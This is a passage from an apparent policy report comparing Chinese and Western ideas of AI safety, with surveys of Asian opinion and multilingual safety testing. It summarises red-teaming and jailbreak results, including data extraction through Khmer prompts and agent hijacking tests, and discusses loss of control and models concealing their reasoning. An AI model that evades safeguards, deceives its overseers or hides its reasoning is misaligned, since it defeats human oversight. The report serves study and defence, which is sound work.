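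Progress on loss of control has been slower and less direct. The 2025 plan proposed a guide to safety "guardrails" that would address it, and TC260's six priorities for 2026 include guardrails and agent safety. A 2026 report that proposes eight new standards for agents focuses on data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report also includes limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Chinese regulators may therefore adopt rules that help prevent loss of control without ranking it as a leading danger.

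Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework's drafters were writing mostly for Chinese ministries and companies, and so probably meant what they wrote. TC260 released version 2.0 at China's annual cybersecurity week, a domestic event, when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly. It does publish an official English translation, which might suggest a diplomatic purpose. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that version 3.0 is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

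### Medium-to-low priority

A November 2025 report from CAICT lists loss of control over AGI as a risk but does not make it a high priority. The report assessed AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia's newsletter, CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries. It gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

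This ranking follows largely from the method, which marks a risk down if the technology is immature and so gives a low rank to a catastrophe that has not begun. People who worry about AGI would object that it may be too late to prepare once the technology matures. The ranking may also be out of date, since CAICT made it before the escapes that TC260 described in 2026. But it is useful evidence because it shows how an important state body makes trade-offs, which speeches seldom do.

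CAICT's report also supports Colville on one point. It says that foreign evaluations tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with China's laws, policies and values. CAICT is a Chinese state institution, so its account of the difference is hard to dismiss as a Western misreading.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) gives a more hopeful impression. MIRI, which began warning about AGI in the 2000s, has collected statements that show China's willingness to cooperate on AI. They include President Xi's call in July 2026 to "forestall loss of control" and a Chinese ambassador's warning to the Security Council in 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". The collection proves that senior officials are willing to discuss loss of control in public, and it gives foreign diplomats statements they can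 quote to Beijing.

But MIRI picked the statements because they were promising, so the selection doesn't show what Chinese leaders say most often or would give up for an agreement. MIRI quotes version 3.0 of the framework on self-improving AI but leaves out the passages on innovation and export controls. Academics also use the strongest language. Four of the 13 entries involve Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and only academics speak of extinction or "existential" risks. The officials talk about keeping AI under control, which can mean several things.

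Even MIRI's paraphrase slightly overstated Xi's remark at first. The July version introduced the remark by saying that he had "warned that AI could escape human control". By October, MIRI had removed the paraphrase and left only the quotation.

The World Internet Conference in November 2025, which the CAC organised, showed the same gap between experts and leaders. Zeng and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh led a report for the conference on the dangers of AI, including threats to "human survival". They wanted countries to be able to stop risky experiments in an emergency. But the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety.

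### What the tests measure

CAICT also tests models. In July 2025 it released an evaluation of 15 open coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Testers checked the models for ordinary faults and tested whether people could use them to write malicious software. CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes.

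A Western tester would look for these risks too. But the way CAICT published the results makes them less useful. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) points out that most are anonymous, so a company choosing a coding model cannot tell which two to avoid.

In another test, CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories. They called this a new type of "content security risk". So CAICT looks for malicious code and for sensitive content, and describes both as *anquan* work.

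CAICT's interest in loss of control has been intermittent. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity". The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and coding models. In February 2026 it launched a new version that includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these subjects, and *AI Safety in China* reported that it was unclear when results for the rest would appear.

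Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is closer to Western testing in its choice of subjects. It compares models from 15 leading developers around the world, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and scores them out of 100. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises the first report, for the third quarter of 2025. Only 40% of models scored above 80 for their safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models were the only families that stayed above 80 on every test. Google's models, like the Chinese ones, missed that mark on at least one test.

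The Monitor also tests honesty, because a model that misrepresents its abilities or intentions could be an early sign of loss of control. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI launched a second version in July 2026 and reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Both *People's Daily* and a Xinhua newspaper have covered the Monitor, so work on these subjects is evidently acceptable to state media. But the Monitor reflects the priorities of one Beijing organisation with strong foreign connections, and the CAC's priorities may be quite different.

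In 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own comparison of several DeepSeek models with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures that Remler, Knight and Singer quoted on DeepSeek's weak safeguards come from this work. To see whether outsiders could hijack an agent, the testers gave it an ordinary task and tried to divert it with malicious instructions.

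The American testers also measured political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. So the US government also treats a chatbot's politics as a security matter when the chatbot is Chinese. But the American finding is a warning to buyers, whereas a developer who fails the CAC's political test cannot legally launch the model in China.

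DeepSeek's results are poor, but they do not show what its developers mean by safety. Weak safeguards may come from a small budget, a rush to release or a belief that users should decide for themselves. The comparison also depends on which Western companies are included. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose panel grades companies from A+ to F, gives a wider view.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Current harms | Existential safety |
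|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

On existential safety, three companies scored higher in the index than all the others, which include Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. Meta also got an F on that subject, so the Chinese companies' F grades don't prove that they understand safety differently. On current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta. Regulation may be part of the reason, since reviewers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had praised Chinese companies for practices that domestic rules require or encourage, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and its index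 rewards disclosure, so companies that test in private score lower.

### Where the meanings meet

The two meanings overlap most on dangers that would hurt the Chinese government as much as anyone else. Chinese and Western experts both want to keep AI from helping terrorists make weapons, stop AI agents from attacking computer networks, and be able to interrupt a system that disobeys. The overlap has grown since 2024 and is greatest among scientists and the people who draft technical standards. In a commentary on version 2.0 that China Daily quotes, Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab listed its aims as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Western researchers would share the aim of protecting humanity's survival, but many would be uneasy about the aim of protecting social stability.

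Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety differ on political speech. The CAC holds that a safe model must avoid criticism of the Party, and Colville considers such a model dangerous. He is right that a shared vocabulary will not resolve this. The two ideas also differ on export controls, which Chinese drafters consider a threat to AI safety and many American officials consider a protection.

"Human control" is somewhere in between. Everyone can agree that people should be able to switch an AI system off. Sheehan and Singer point out that AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control. This gives Beijing a strong reason to prevent it, which makes cooperation easier. However, the methods that make a model obey its operators also make it better at censorship.

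The two kinds of safety could conflict within one model. Researchers who worry about deception want a model to report what it has learned and to show its reasoning. A developer who has to keep forbidden subjects out of R1's visible reasoning could train the model to conceal part of its thinking, which would make it harder to tell whether it was also concealing something more dangerous. No published test seems to have checked whether political training has this effect.

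## What researchers and publics in Asia think about AI risk

Officials, companies and scientists wrote most of the documents that analysts use to compare Chinese and Western ideas of safety. Surveys add the views of ordinary people. They give some support to the claim that Asians are optimistic about AI, but much less to the claim that Asians therefore care less about its risks, although surveys are the usual evidence for both of these common claims.

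### Where the claim comes from

The polling company Ipsos has surveyed attitudes to AI every year since 2022. Its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that people in Asia and Latin America are, on average, more likely than others to think AI has more benefits than drawbacks, and to be excited about products that use it. Stanford HAI gives figures by country for the previous year, when Ipsos questioned 23,216 adults in 30 countries. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half in either country agreed that "Products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". In China, 78% expected AI to save them time, compared with 56% worldwide.

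Asian publics look less enthusiastic in surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) draws on interviews with 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025 and with 5,023 Americans that June. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

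Half of Americans and 39% of Britons were mainly concerned about AI. The share was lower in all four Asian countries for which the table below gives Pew figures, but few people there were mainly excited, so these publics are better described as less worried than as optimistic. Indonesia's excited share was only one point above Britain's. South Korea and Israel were the only countries of the 25 where excited people outnumbered concerned ones.

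The largest of the three surveys, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Interviews began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The accounting firm KPMG, which sells advice on AI, paid for part of the work, but the university's researchers ran it independently. They asked people whether the benefits of AI outweighed the risks for them personally, and whether existing laws and safeguards were adequate.

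All figures in the table are percentages. A dash means that the survey did not cover the country or that no figure is available.

| Country | Mainly concerned (Pew) | Mainly excited (Pew) | Benefits outweigh risks (Melbourne) | Safeguards are adequate (Melbourne) | Trust own country to regulate AI (Pew) | Trust own government to regulate AI (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | – | – | 69 | 69 | – | – |
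| India | 19 | 16 | 55 | 73 | 89 | 65 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 14 | – | – | 74 | 76 |
| Japan | 28 | 16 | 41 | 23 | 41 | 32 |
| South Korea | 16 | 22 | 49 | 37 | 55 | 46 |
| Singapore | – | – | 47 | 52 | – | 81 |
| Britain | 39 | 13 | 37 | 33 | 57 | 39 |
| United States | 50 | 10 | 35 | 29 | 44 | 31 |

The Melbourne results suggest that a country's wealth matters at least as much as its continent. Half of people in emerging economies said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 38% in advanced ones. Nigerians were even more positive than the Chinese, at 74%, and Egyptians were more positive than Indians. China and India fit the emerging group, while Japan is close to the advanced average. But wealth does not explain everything, because South Korea and Singapore had the highest shares of any advanced economies.

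### People can expect benefits and still worry

Concern about risks varied much less between countries than hopes of benefits did. Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 possible harms, including cyberattacks, misinformation, job losses and system failure. On average, 79% of people in advanced economies and 78% in emerging ones were at least moderately concerned. Across the 47 countries, the figure ranged from 67% in China to 87% in Greece.

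The ranking for cybersecurity is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that Asians care less. Singapore ranked seventh by share of people concerned, South Korea 21st and India 33rd, while Britain was 24th and the United States 35th. Japan and China fit the stereotype better, ranking 43rd and last.

In most countries the greatest worry was either cybersecurity or the loss of human contact. In China it was job loss, alone or tied with another risk. Yet Ipsos found that people in China were among the most hopeful about AI's effect on their own jobs and the job market. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, or many people in China may expect AI to improve most jobs while fearing that some workers will lose theirs.

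Hope and worry about AI can evidently rise together. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people in the Ipsos survey who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59%, and the share who were nervous also rose, to 52%. In Gillespie and colleagues' model of what leads people to trust AI, expected benefits had almost three times as much influence as concern about risks. Their data come from a single round of interviews, so the model can't prove what causes trust, but it is consistent with people using AI eagerly while still thinking it dangerous.

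Attitudes to AI can change quickly, as they have in India. In the Melbourne survey, the share of Indians who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72% in 2022 to 55% two years later. Ipsos then found that nervousness about AI in India rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country it surveyed, while excitement rose only two points. A stable cultural trait is unlikely to explain such large, rapid changes.

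More fundamentally, none of these questions is about catastrophic risk. Pew asked about AI in daily life, and Ipsos about products and services. The nearest items on Melbourne's list were "system failure" and "manipulation or harmful use", which could mean anything from a crashed banking app to a terrorist attack. A person may enjoy using a chatbot and still fear an engineered pandemic, or worry about their job without ever having thought about humans losing control of AI. These surveys therefore can't show whether Asian publics care less than Western ones about the dangers that AI safety researchers consider gravest.

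### Differences within Asia

Asian countries differ from one another about as much as they differ from the West, most clearly in how much people trust their government. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the highest share of any country. Japan's share was the second lowest at 32%, just above that of the United States. In the Melbourne survey, only 23% of Japanese people thought existing safeguards were adequate, the same share as in Finland and New Zealand. Japanese attitudes to AI regulation look more like those of a sceptical Western country than like those of India or China.

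Asians also disagree about which foreign governments they would trust to regulate AI. Pew found that 64% of Indonesians trusted China to do so effectively, while 54% trusted the United States. In India, 64% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Trust in China was 21% in South Korea and 7% in Japan, the lowest of the 25 countries surveyed. In every country, people with a favourable view of China were more likely to trust it on AI, so the answers probably reflect attitudes to foreign relations more than attitudes to AI. They still matter for an organiser who hopes that one Asian government can speak for the region, because many people in neighbouring countries would object.

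Views also differ by age within countries. In Japan, 38% of adults aged 50 or over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 14% of those under 35. The gap between the same age groups in the United States was only seven points. Young Japanese were also much more likely than older Japanese to have heard a lot about AI (77% compared with 39%). A national average for Japan therefore depends heavily on how many older people the pollsters reach.

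### Do optimists want less regulation?

Some evidence fits the idea that optimism leads people to dismiss AI's risks and so see less need for rules. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of people overall thought AI needed regulation, compared with 48% in India, the only country where fewer than half agreed. Indians were also the most likely to think existing safeguards were adequate. India was one of four countries, along with Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, where most people thought there was already too much regulation.

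A different question reversed this result. In a survey for Google, Ipsos asked people in 21 countries whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation. India had the highest share of people who chose regulation, at 54%, compared with 33% in Japan and 30% in South Korea. Respondents may have taken "regulation" to mean red tape in one survey and protection for workers in the other. In any case, one question is not enough to describe a whole country as for or against regulation.

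China is a clearer case against the claim. Most people there said AI needed regulation, although China was second only to Nigeria in the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks. And 49% knew of laws or policies on AI, the highest share in any of the 47 countries and nearly three times the average. China has had binding rules for chatbots for several years, so people may feel hopeful partly because they believe the government has AI under control. It may also be that people who already like AI assume the rules are good.

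Pew's interviews show a similar link between enthusiasm and trust. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI trusted their country to regulate it more than people who were mainly concerned did. In South Korea, 66% of the excited group trusted their country to do so, compared with 40% of the concerned group. The figures were 52% and 32% in Japan, and 81% and 69% in Indonesia. Trusting a regulator is different from wanting more regulation, since a Singaporean who trusts the government may see no need for new laws, while a Japanese citizen who distrusts it may want stricter ones.

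Support for regulation also varies with income and age. In the Melbourne survey, 54% of people with high incomes thought AI needed regulation, compared with more than 70% of everyone else. People under 35 were less likely than older people to see a need for it. These groups used AI more and reported more benefits from it, but they were just as concerned about harm as other people, so lower support for regulation does not imply less concern among individuals either.

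### Who answers, and how

The Melbourne team surveyed people online, which is a serious limitation in poorer countries. More than 80% of employees in its Indian sample said they used AI at work at least every few months. Pew interviewed Indians face to face at about the same time and found that 35% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI. Another 19% did not answer the question. Both results may be accurate, but the Melbourne survey leaves out Indians who are not online. Those who are online are more likely to be young and well off, and these groups see the least need for regulation.

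Researchers can partly correct for unrepresentative samples. Stanford HAI notes that the differences between countries in the Melbourne survey remained after adjustments for age and education. But adjustments cannot add people whom an online survey never reached. In China, people over 65 made up only 10% of the sample, when they should have made up 17%. Those who did answer may be unusual for their age, since they were comfortable filling in a long online questionnaire.

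Answers from face-to-face interviews can also be hard to interpret. Although many Indians had not heard of AI, 89% trusted their country to regulate it effectively, and 71% had "a lot" of trust. Many must have been expressing confidence in India or its government rather than judging its AI policy. In most countries, Pew also found more trust among supporters of the governing party.

Political caution in survey answers is hardest to measure in China. People who doubt the government's rules may not say so, even in an anonymous questionnaire. This would inflate the share who called safeguards adequate (69%), though it should have less effect on answers about job losses or personal benefits. Pew's 2025 survey did not include China, so there is no face-to-face or telephone sample for comparison.

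Translation could also change the results. For each language, Gillespie and colleagues had one professional translate the questionnaire and another translate it back into English. This catches plain mistakes, but not a word that is correct and broader than the original. One statement in the questionnaire was that current law helps ensure the use of AI is safe. The natural Chinese word for "safe" is *anquan*, which also means "secure", so some respondents may have thought of national security or data theft.

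People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Psychologists have often found that Japanese respondents choose the middle of a scale more than Americans do. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans and 55% of Japanese said they were equally concerned and excited, the two highest shares among the 25 countries. They may have had mixed feelings or just preferred a moderate answer. A preference for the middle makes a country look calm in Pew's headline figure, which counts only people who were *mainly* concerned. It would make a country look worried in the Melbourne survey, which counted concern "to a moderate extent", the middle of its scale, as concern. These differences make comparisons of Japan with the United States less certain.

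### What researchers expect

The best-known survey of experts dates from 2016 and is now mainly of historical interest. Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports that the 352 respondents gave this an even chance of happening within 45 years. Respondents from Asia expected it in about 30 years, and those from North America in about 74.

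Grace and colleagues grouped people by where they took their first degree, so the "Asian" group presumably included many who worked at American universities or companies. Only about a fifth of the researchers they contacted replied. Still, the 44-year gap in forecasts is striking, and it counts against the idea that Asians take advanced AI less seriously. People who expect machines to overtake them during their careers have more reason to prepare than people who don't expect it in their lifetimes. But an early forecast does not show whether a researcher welcomes or fears the event.

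In a larger round in 2023, with 2,778 researchers, the even-chance date for the whole group was 2047, almost exactly what the Asian group had predicted seven years earlier. The rest of the field seems to have moved towards the Asian view, although the two samples are not directly comparable because the later one covered more conferences. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The headline results were not split by region, so they do not show whether Asian researchers were more or less worried than others.

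In the United States, AI experts appear to tend to be more optimistic about AI than the public. In a Pew survey reported by Stanford HAI, 73% of AI experts living in the United States expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. Experts were also more hopeful about AI's effects on medicine and the economy. An optimistic answer from an engineer in Shenzhen could therefore reflect their profession as much as their country. Separating the two influences would require asking experts and the public in both China and the United States the same questions about catastrophic risk.

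Chinese scientists' signatures on the IDAIS statements are more direct evidence of concern than any of these forecasts, but the signatories are a small, selected group.

### Control or connection

Some psychologists think culture affects what people want from AI more than how much they like it. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues at Stanford compared Chinese people with Americans of European and African descent. They drew on a well-known theory that European American culture encourages people to see themselves as independent and acting on the world around them, while Chinese culture encourages them to see themselves as part of that world and open to its influence.

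The team asked participants to imagine future AI systems and say what qualities they would want in them. Chinese participants cared more than European Americans about feeling connected to AI and were more willing to let it influence them. European Americans cared more about keeping control over it. African Americans shared some preferences with each group, so the results do not show a simple East-West divide.

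If these preferences affect policy, a campaign built on the fear of losing control of AI might work better in the United States than in China, where people might respond more to the worry that AI will damage relationships or disturb social harmony. But the participants were thinking about helpful systems, and a person who wants a warm relationship with a household assistant may still want to be able to switch off an AI that attacks a power grid. Researchers also cannot assign people to a culture at random, so other differences between the groups, such as their experience with AI, may explain part of the result.

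The finding also may not apply to the rest of East Asia. When Ipsos and Google asked people in 21 countries how they felt about using AI for companionship, very few Japanese were "extremely excited", compared with more than 20% of Indians. Another 18% of Japanese said they did not know, the highest share of any country surveyed. If a general East Asian wish for connection explained the finding, Japan should have been one of the more enthusiastic countries.

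### Asking people to deliberate

Taiwan has tried giving people time and information to consider a subject, which polls don't do. In March 2024 its digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, inviting people to discuss how to protect the public from false information online. One urgent problem was fake advertisements that used AI to imitate celebrities and sell fraudulent investments. The ministry chose about 450 volunteers who together resembled the population in age, region and other characteristics. They met online in groups of about ten and questioned experts.

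The participants strongly supported making online platforms check who was paying for advertisements, and wanted platforms that failed to do so to share responsibility for victims' losses. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with similar duties. Scams were already a major political issue in Taiwan, so the government might have acted anyway, but the assembly gave it evidence that ordinary people would accept strict rules after hearing the arguments. Most of the participants had seen scams on their own phones. An assembly on loss of control would be harder to run, because its members would depend much more on what the organisers' experts told them.

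The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit that has worked with Taiwan's digital ministry, runs the Global Dialogues. Each round asks about 1,000 people in dozens of countries what they hope for and fear from AI. Participants can respond to one another's statements as well as to set questions, which can bring up worries that the set questions leave out. But each round includes too few Indonesians or Koreans to represent either public, and people without internet access cannot take part.

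## Whether testing in Asian languages changes what is found

Tests can show how AI systems behave when people in Asia use them, which surveys of opinion cannot. A model might refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in Thai, in which case an English test would miss the danger. If the model refuses in both languages, including testers from Bangkok makes the field more representative without changing its findings. Testers have found both outcomes, depending on the language, the model and the kind of harm.

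### A literature mostly about English

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on large language models from 2020 to 2024. They searched for abstracts containing "safe" or "safety" in the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which they considered more linguistically diverse than the main machine-learning conferences. They discarded the 28% of papers that were about something else and sorted the rest into work on English alone, one other language, or several languages.

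English-only papers outnumbered all the others in every year, by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. The gap would have widened somewhat even if English's share had stayed the same, because the field grew. Research on other languages grew too, but more slowly. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Languages such as Telugu, which tens of millions of Indians speak, appeared mostly in studies that covered many languages at once and gave little detail on any of them. About half of the English-only papers did not name the language they had studied.

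The search terms may exaggerate the gap, because a study of hate speech in Hindi need not use the word "safety". But a tenfold difference between English and Chinese is too large for the choice of keyword to explain. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also criticises this review and others for not following a formal protocol for choosing papers. (A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few tools for training or testing models.)

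Developers have a similar gap. Of 24 leading models with published reports, 20 supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming in several languages.

Yong and colleagues want conferences to publish the list of languages each paper covers, which authors already supply privately, and to run special sessions on multilingual safety. They ask researchers to write tests that reflect how people talk, including switching languages mid-sentence, and to work with native speakers on training data that captures local ideas of harm. They also want to know why only some safety training carries over from one language to another.

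Their most practical proposal is to report a model's score in its worst language as well as its average. To show why, they reworked results from *All Languages Matter* (2023), which tested four models in ten languages. The table gives the scores for English and four Asian languages. A higher score means fewer harmful answers, and a dash means no score.

| Model | English | Chinese | Japanese | Hindi | Bengali |
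|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99.0 | 91.9 | 79.0 | 81.7 | 62.6 |
| PaLM-2 | 89.7 | 78.4 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 78.1 |
| Llama-2 | 85.4 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 63.5 | – |
| Vicuna | 94.0 | 89.4 | 60.2 | 36.8 | 18.4 |

An English-only test would have ranked Vicuna as safer than PaLM-2, but in Bengali Vicuna scored 60 points lower. These models are obsolete, but their results show that testing in Asian languages can reverse which of two models appears safer.

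### The institutes' joint exercises

The international network of AI safety institutes has published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a "proof-of-concept". According to a summary by Korea AISI, the pilot tested one of Meta's Llama models on mathematics, reading and general knowledge. It showed that institutes could test a model together in several languages, but the questions hardly tested safety.

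Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Vij, Chua and colleagues report the full results in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages: Cantonese, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Telugu, Farsi, French and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A third model classified each answer as acceptable or not. People fluent in the language then reviewed the answer too, and their verdict counted when it differed from the model's.

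On average, 15% of one model's answers and 26% of the other's were unacceptable. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Results were weakest on jailbreaking, where at least one model failed about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in other languages, by as much as 14 points for one model.

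The automatic judge was a bigger problem than these averages suggest. Its ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi and 6.7% in Korean. The most common mismatch occurred when the model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In Farsi, the judge also missed refusals in the middle of an answer, where a polite Farsi speaker might put them. It also approved a story about a gunslinger with a Western name but rejected the equivalent story about a man with an Afghan name.

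The network's third exercise tested AI agents in nine languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 156 tasks per language in which an agent might commit fraud or leak sensitive information. One model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14% and 35%. English had a slight lead overall, at about 40% for the two models together, but this lead disappeared or reversed for some kinds of task. The choice of model mattered much more, with one averaging 46% and the other 23%.

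These pass rates reflect more than safety, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or being unable to use a tool. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between languages mean little.

Seah and colleagues used two automatic judges this time. One disagreed with the human judges on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. Both were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. They were usually too lenient, but stricter than the human judges in Mandarin. An institute that relied on automatic scoring to save money would therefore get its least reliable results in languages that researchers already neglect.

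### Singapore's two challenges

The joint exercises mostly used translated questions, but Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) had local people write their own. In November 2024 it brought together 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine Asian countries including China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, to look for cultural bias in four models: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Cohere's Aya and Singapore's own SEA-LION. The organisers told the experts to behave like ordinary users, and 86% of the biased answers they found came after a single question.

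IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) says that reviewers confirmed bias in 49.2% of the English answers that testers had flagged and 67.2% of those in regional languages. These figures measure how often reviewers agreed with testers. They are not failure rates, because they leave out the answers that nobody flagged. Staff linked to IMDA reviewed the English answers, while each country supplied its own reviewer for the regional language. The 18-point gap may partly reflect stricter reviewers, or testers who were more fluent in their own language.

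The second challenge, the 14-country test for data leaks in January 2026, made a fairer comparison because the first-language and English versions of its seven simulated applications were otherwise the same. More than 80 testers attacked them. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) gives success rates for four kinds of attack. Two kinds succeeded clearly more often in the first-language versions than in English (59% compared with 48%, and 53% compared with 22%). The third showed almost no difference (47% and 46%), and the fourth succeeded more often in English (38% compared with 26%).

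GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* quotes an IMDA official's warning that safeguards which seem robust in English "can quietly fail" in other languages. The first two results fit that warning, but the English safeguards were not robust either, failing in a fifth to a half of attempts. The same people also attacked both versions, so practice on one may have helped them with the other.

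IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one tester needed more than an hour to get the data out of an application in English, but got it from the same application with the first question in Khmer. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that an English result can badly mislead a Cambodian company that wants to use the product.

Weaknesses also varied between regional languages. Vietnamese testers quickly found an approach that worked in Vietnamese, but had much less success with their Vietnamese prompts on applications in other languages, such as Malay. A model that passes testing in one Southeast Asian language therefore still needs testing in the region's other languages.

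### Why a model fails

A model can fail outside English because it has weaker safeguards in that language, because it understands the language poorly, or because it does not recognise a local harm. These causes need different remedies.

When a model writes a language well but still gives dangerous answers, the most likely explanation is weaker safeguards. The poor jailbreaking results in Japanese and Korean fit this explanation, since one of the two models officially supported both languages. *MPO* (2025) provides more direct evidence by measuring how strongly three small open models favoured safe answers over unsafe ones. This preference was weaker in lower-resource languages. But a model that understands a language badly may have trouble telling any two answers apart, so the measure does not fully separate weak safeguards from poor language ability.

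One model tested in Cantonese answered entirely in English half the time and entirely in Mandarin another 42% of the time. In Telugu, some answers were nonsense. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that such basic language failures often distort safety tests. They can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. A French reviewer found an answer that counted as safe only because the model had misunderstood the request. IMDA suspects the opposite problem in Khmer, where the application may not have recognised that several ordinary phrases all referred to the secret it was supposed to protect.

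A model that improves in Khmer may therefore recognise more attempts to trick it, but it may also give competent answers to harmful requests that it used to answer incoherently. Testers can tell these effects apart more easily if they also ask harmless questions in the same language and score the quality of the answers separately. Seah and colleagues did some of this and found at least 95% of the agents' output comprehensible in every language, so incomprehensible output cannot explain most of the failures in that exercise.

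Local harms are different because they can occur in perfect English. One Singaporean tester asked a model for a short conversation between three prisoners, convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, without naming them. The model called the gambler Kok Wei, the drunkard Siva and the drug user Razif. A Singaporean would recognise a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay man, each matched with a vice that local stereotypes assign to his ethnic group. A reader in Ohio would miss this, and so would a filter that looks for slurs, because no word in the conversation is offensive.

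A standard English test would miss this harm, and so would a Malay translation of it. The tester used English but needed to know which names belong to which groups and what people say about those groups. The answer still needs careful interpretation, since any assignment of three names to three crimes might offend someone. To establish a bias, testers would have to repeat the request many times and see whether the same pairings kept appearing.

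Language and culture are harder to separate in a case from Thailand. A tester gave a model a false and insulting definition of an idiom about older women, and the model repeated it. The idiom describes someone clever or experienced, and only someone who knew it could have noticed the mistake. The model may have lacked the vocabulary to correct it, or may have been too prone to agree with the user.

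### Older and newer models

The gap between languages seems to have narrowed since the first chatbots. ChatGPT scored 36 points lower in Bengali than in English in the 2023 test, while the models in the ten-language exercise mostly stayed within 15% of their English results. In the agent exercise, English had no consistent advantage.

But these tests used different questions, languages and scoring, and neither of the later exercises included Bengali. None of them compared successive generations of one model on the same questions. The later tests also mostly used small or medium-sized open models, and even the newest results, from January 2026, come from two models with 27 billion parameters. Frontier models at the end of 2026 are far more capable and may have better safeguards in Thai or Hindi, so it would be unwise to assume either that they share the old weaknesses or that their developers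 have fixed them.

### Local evaluators or better translation?

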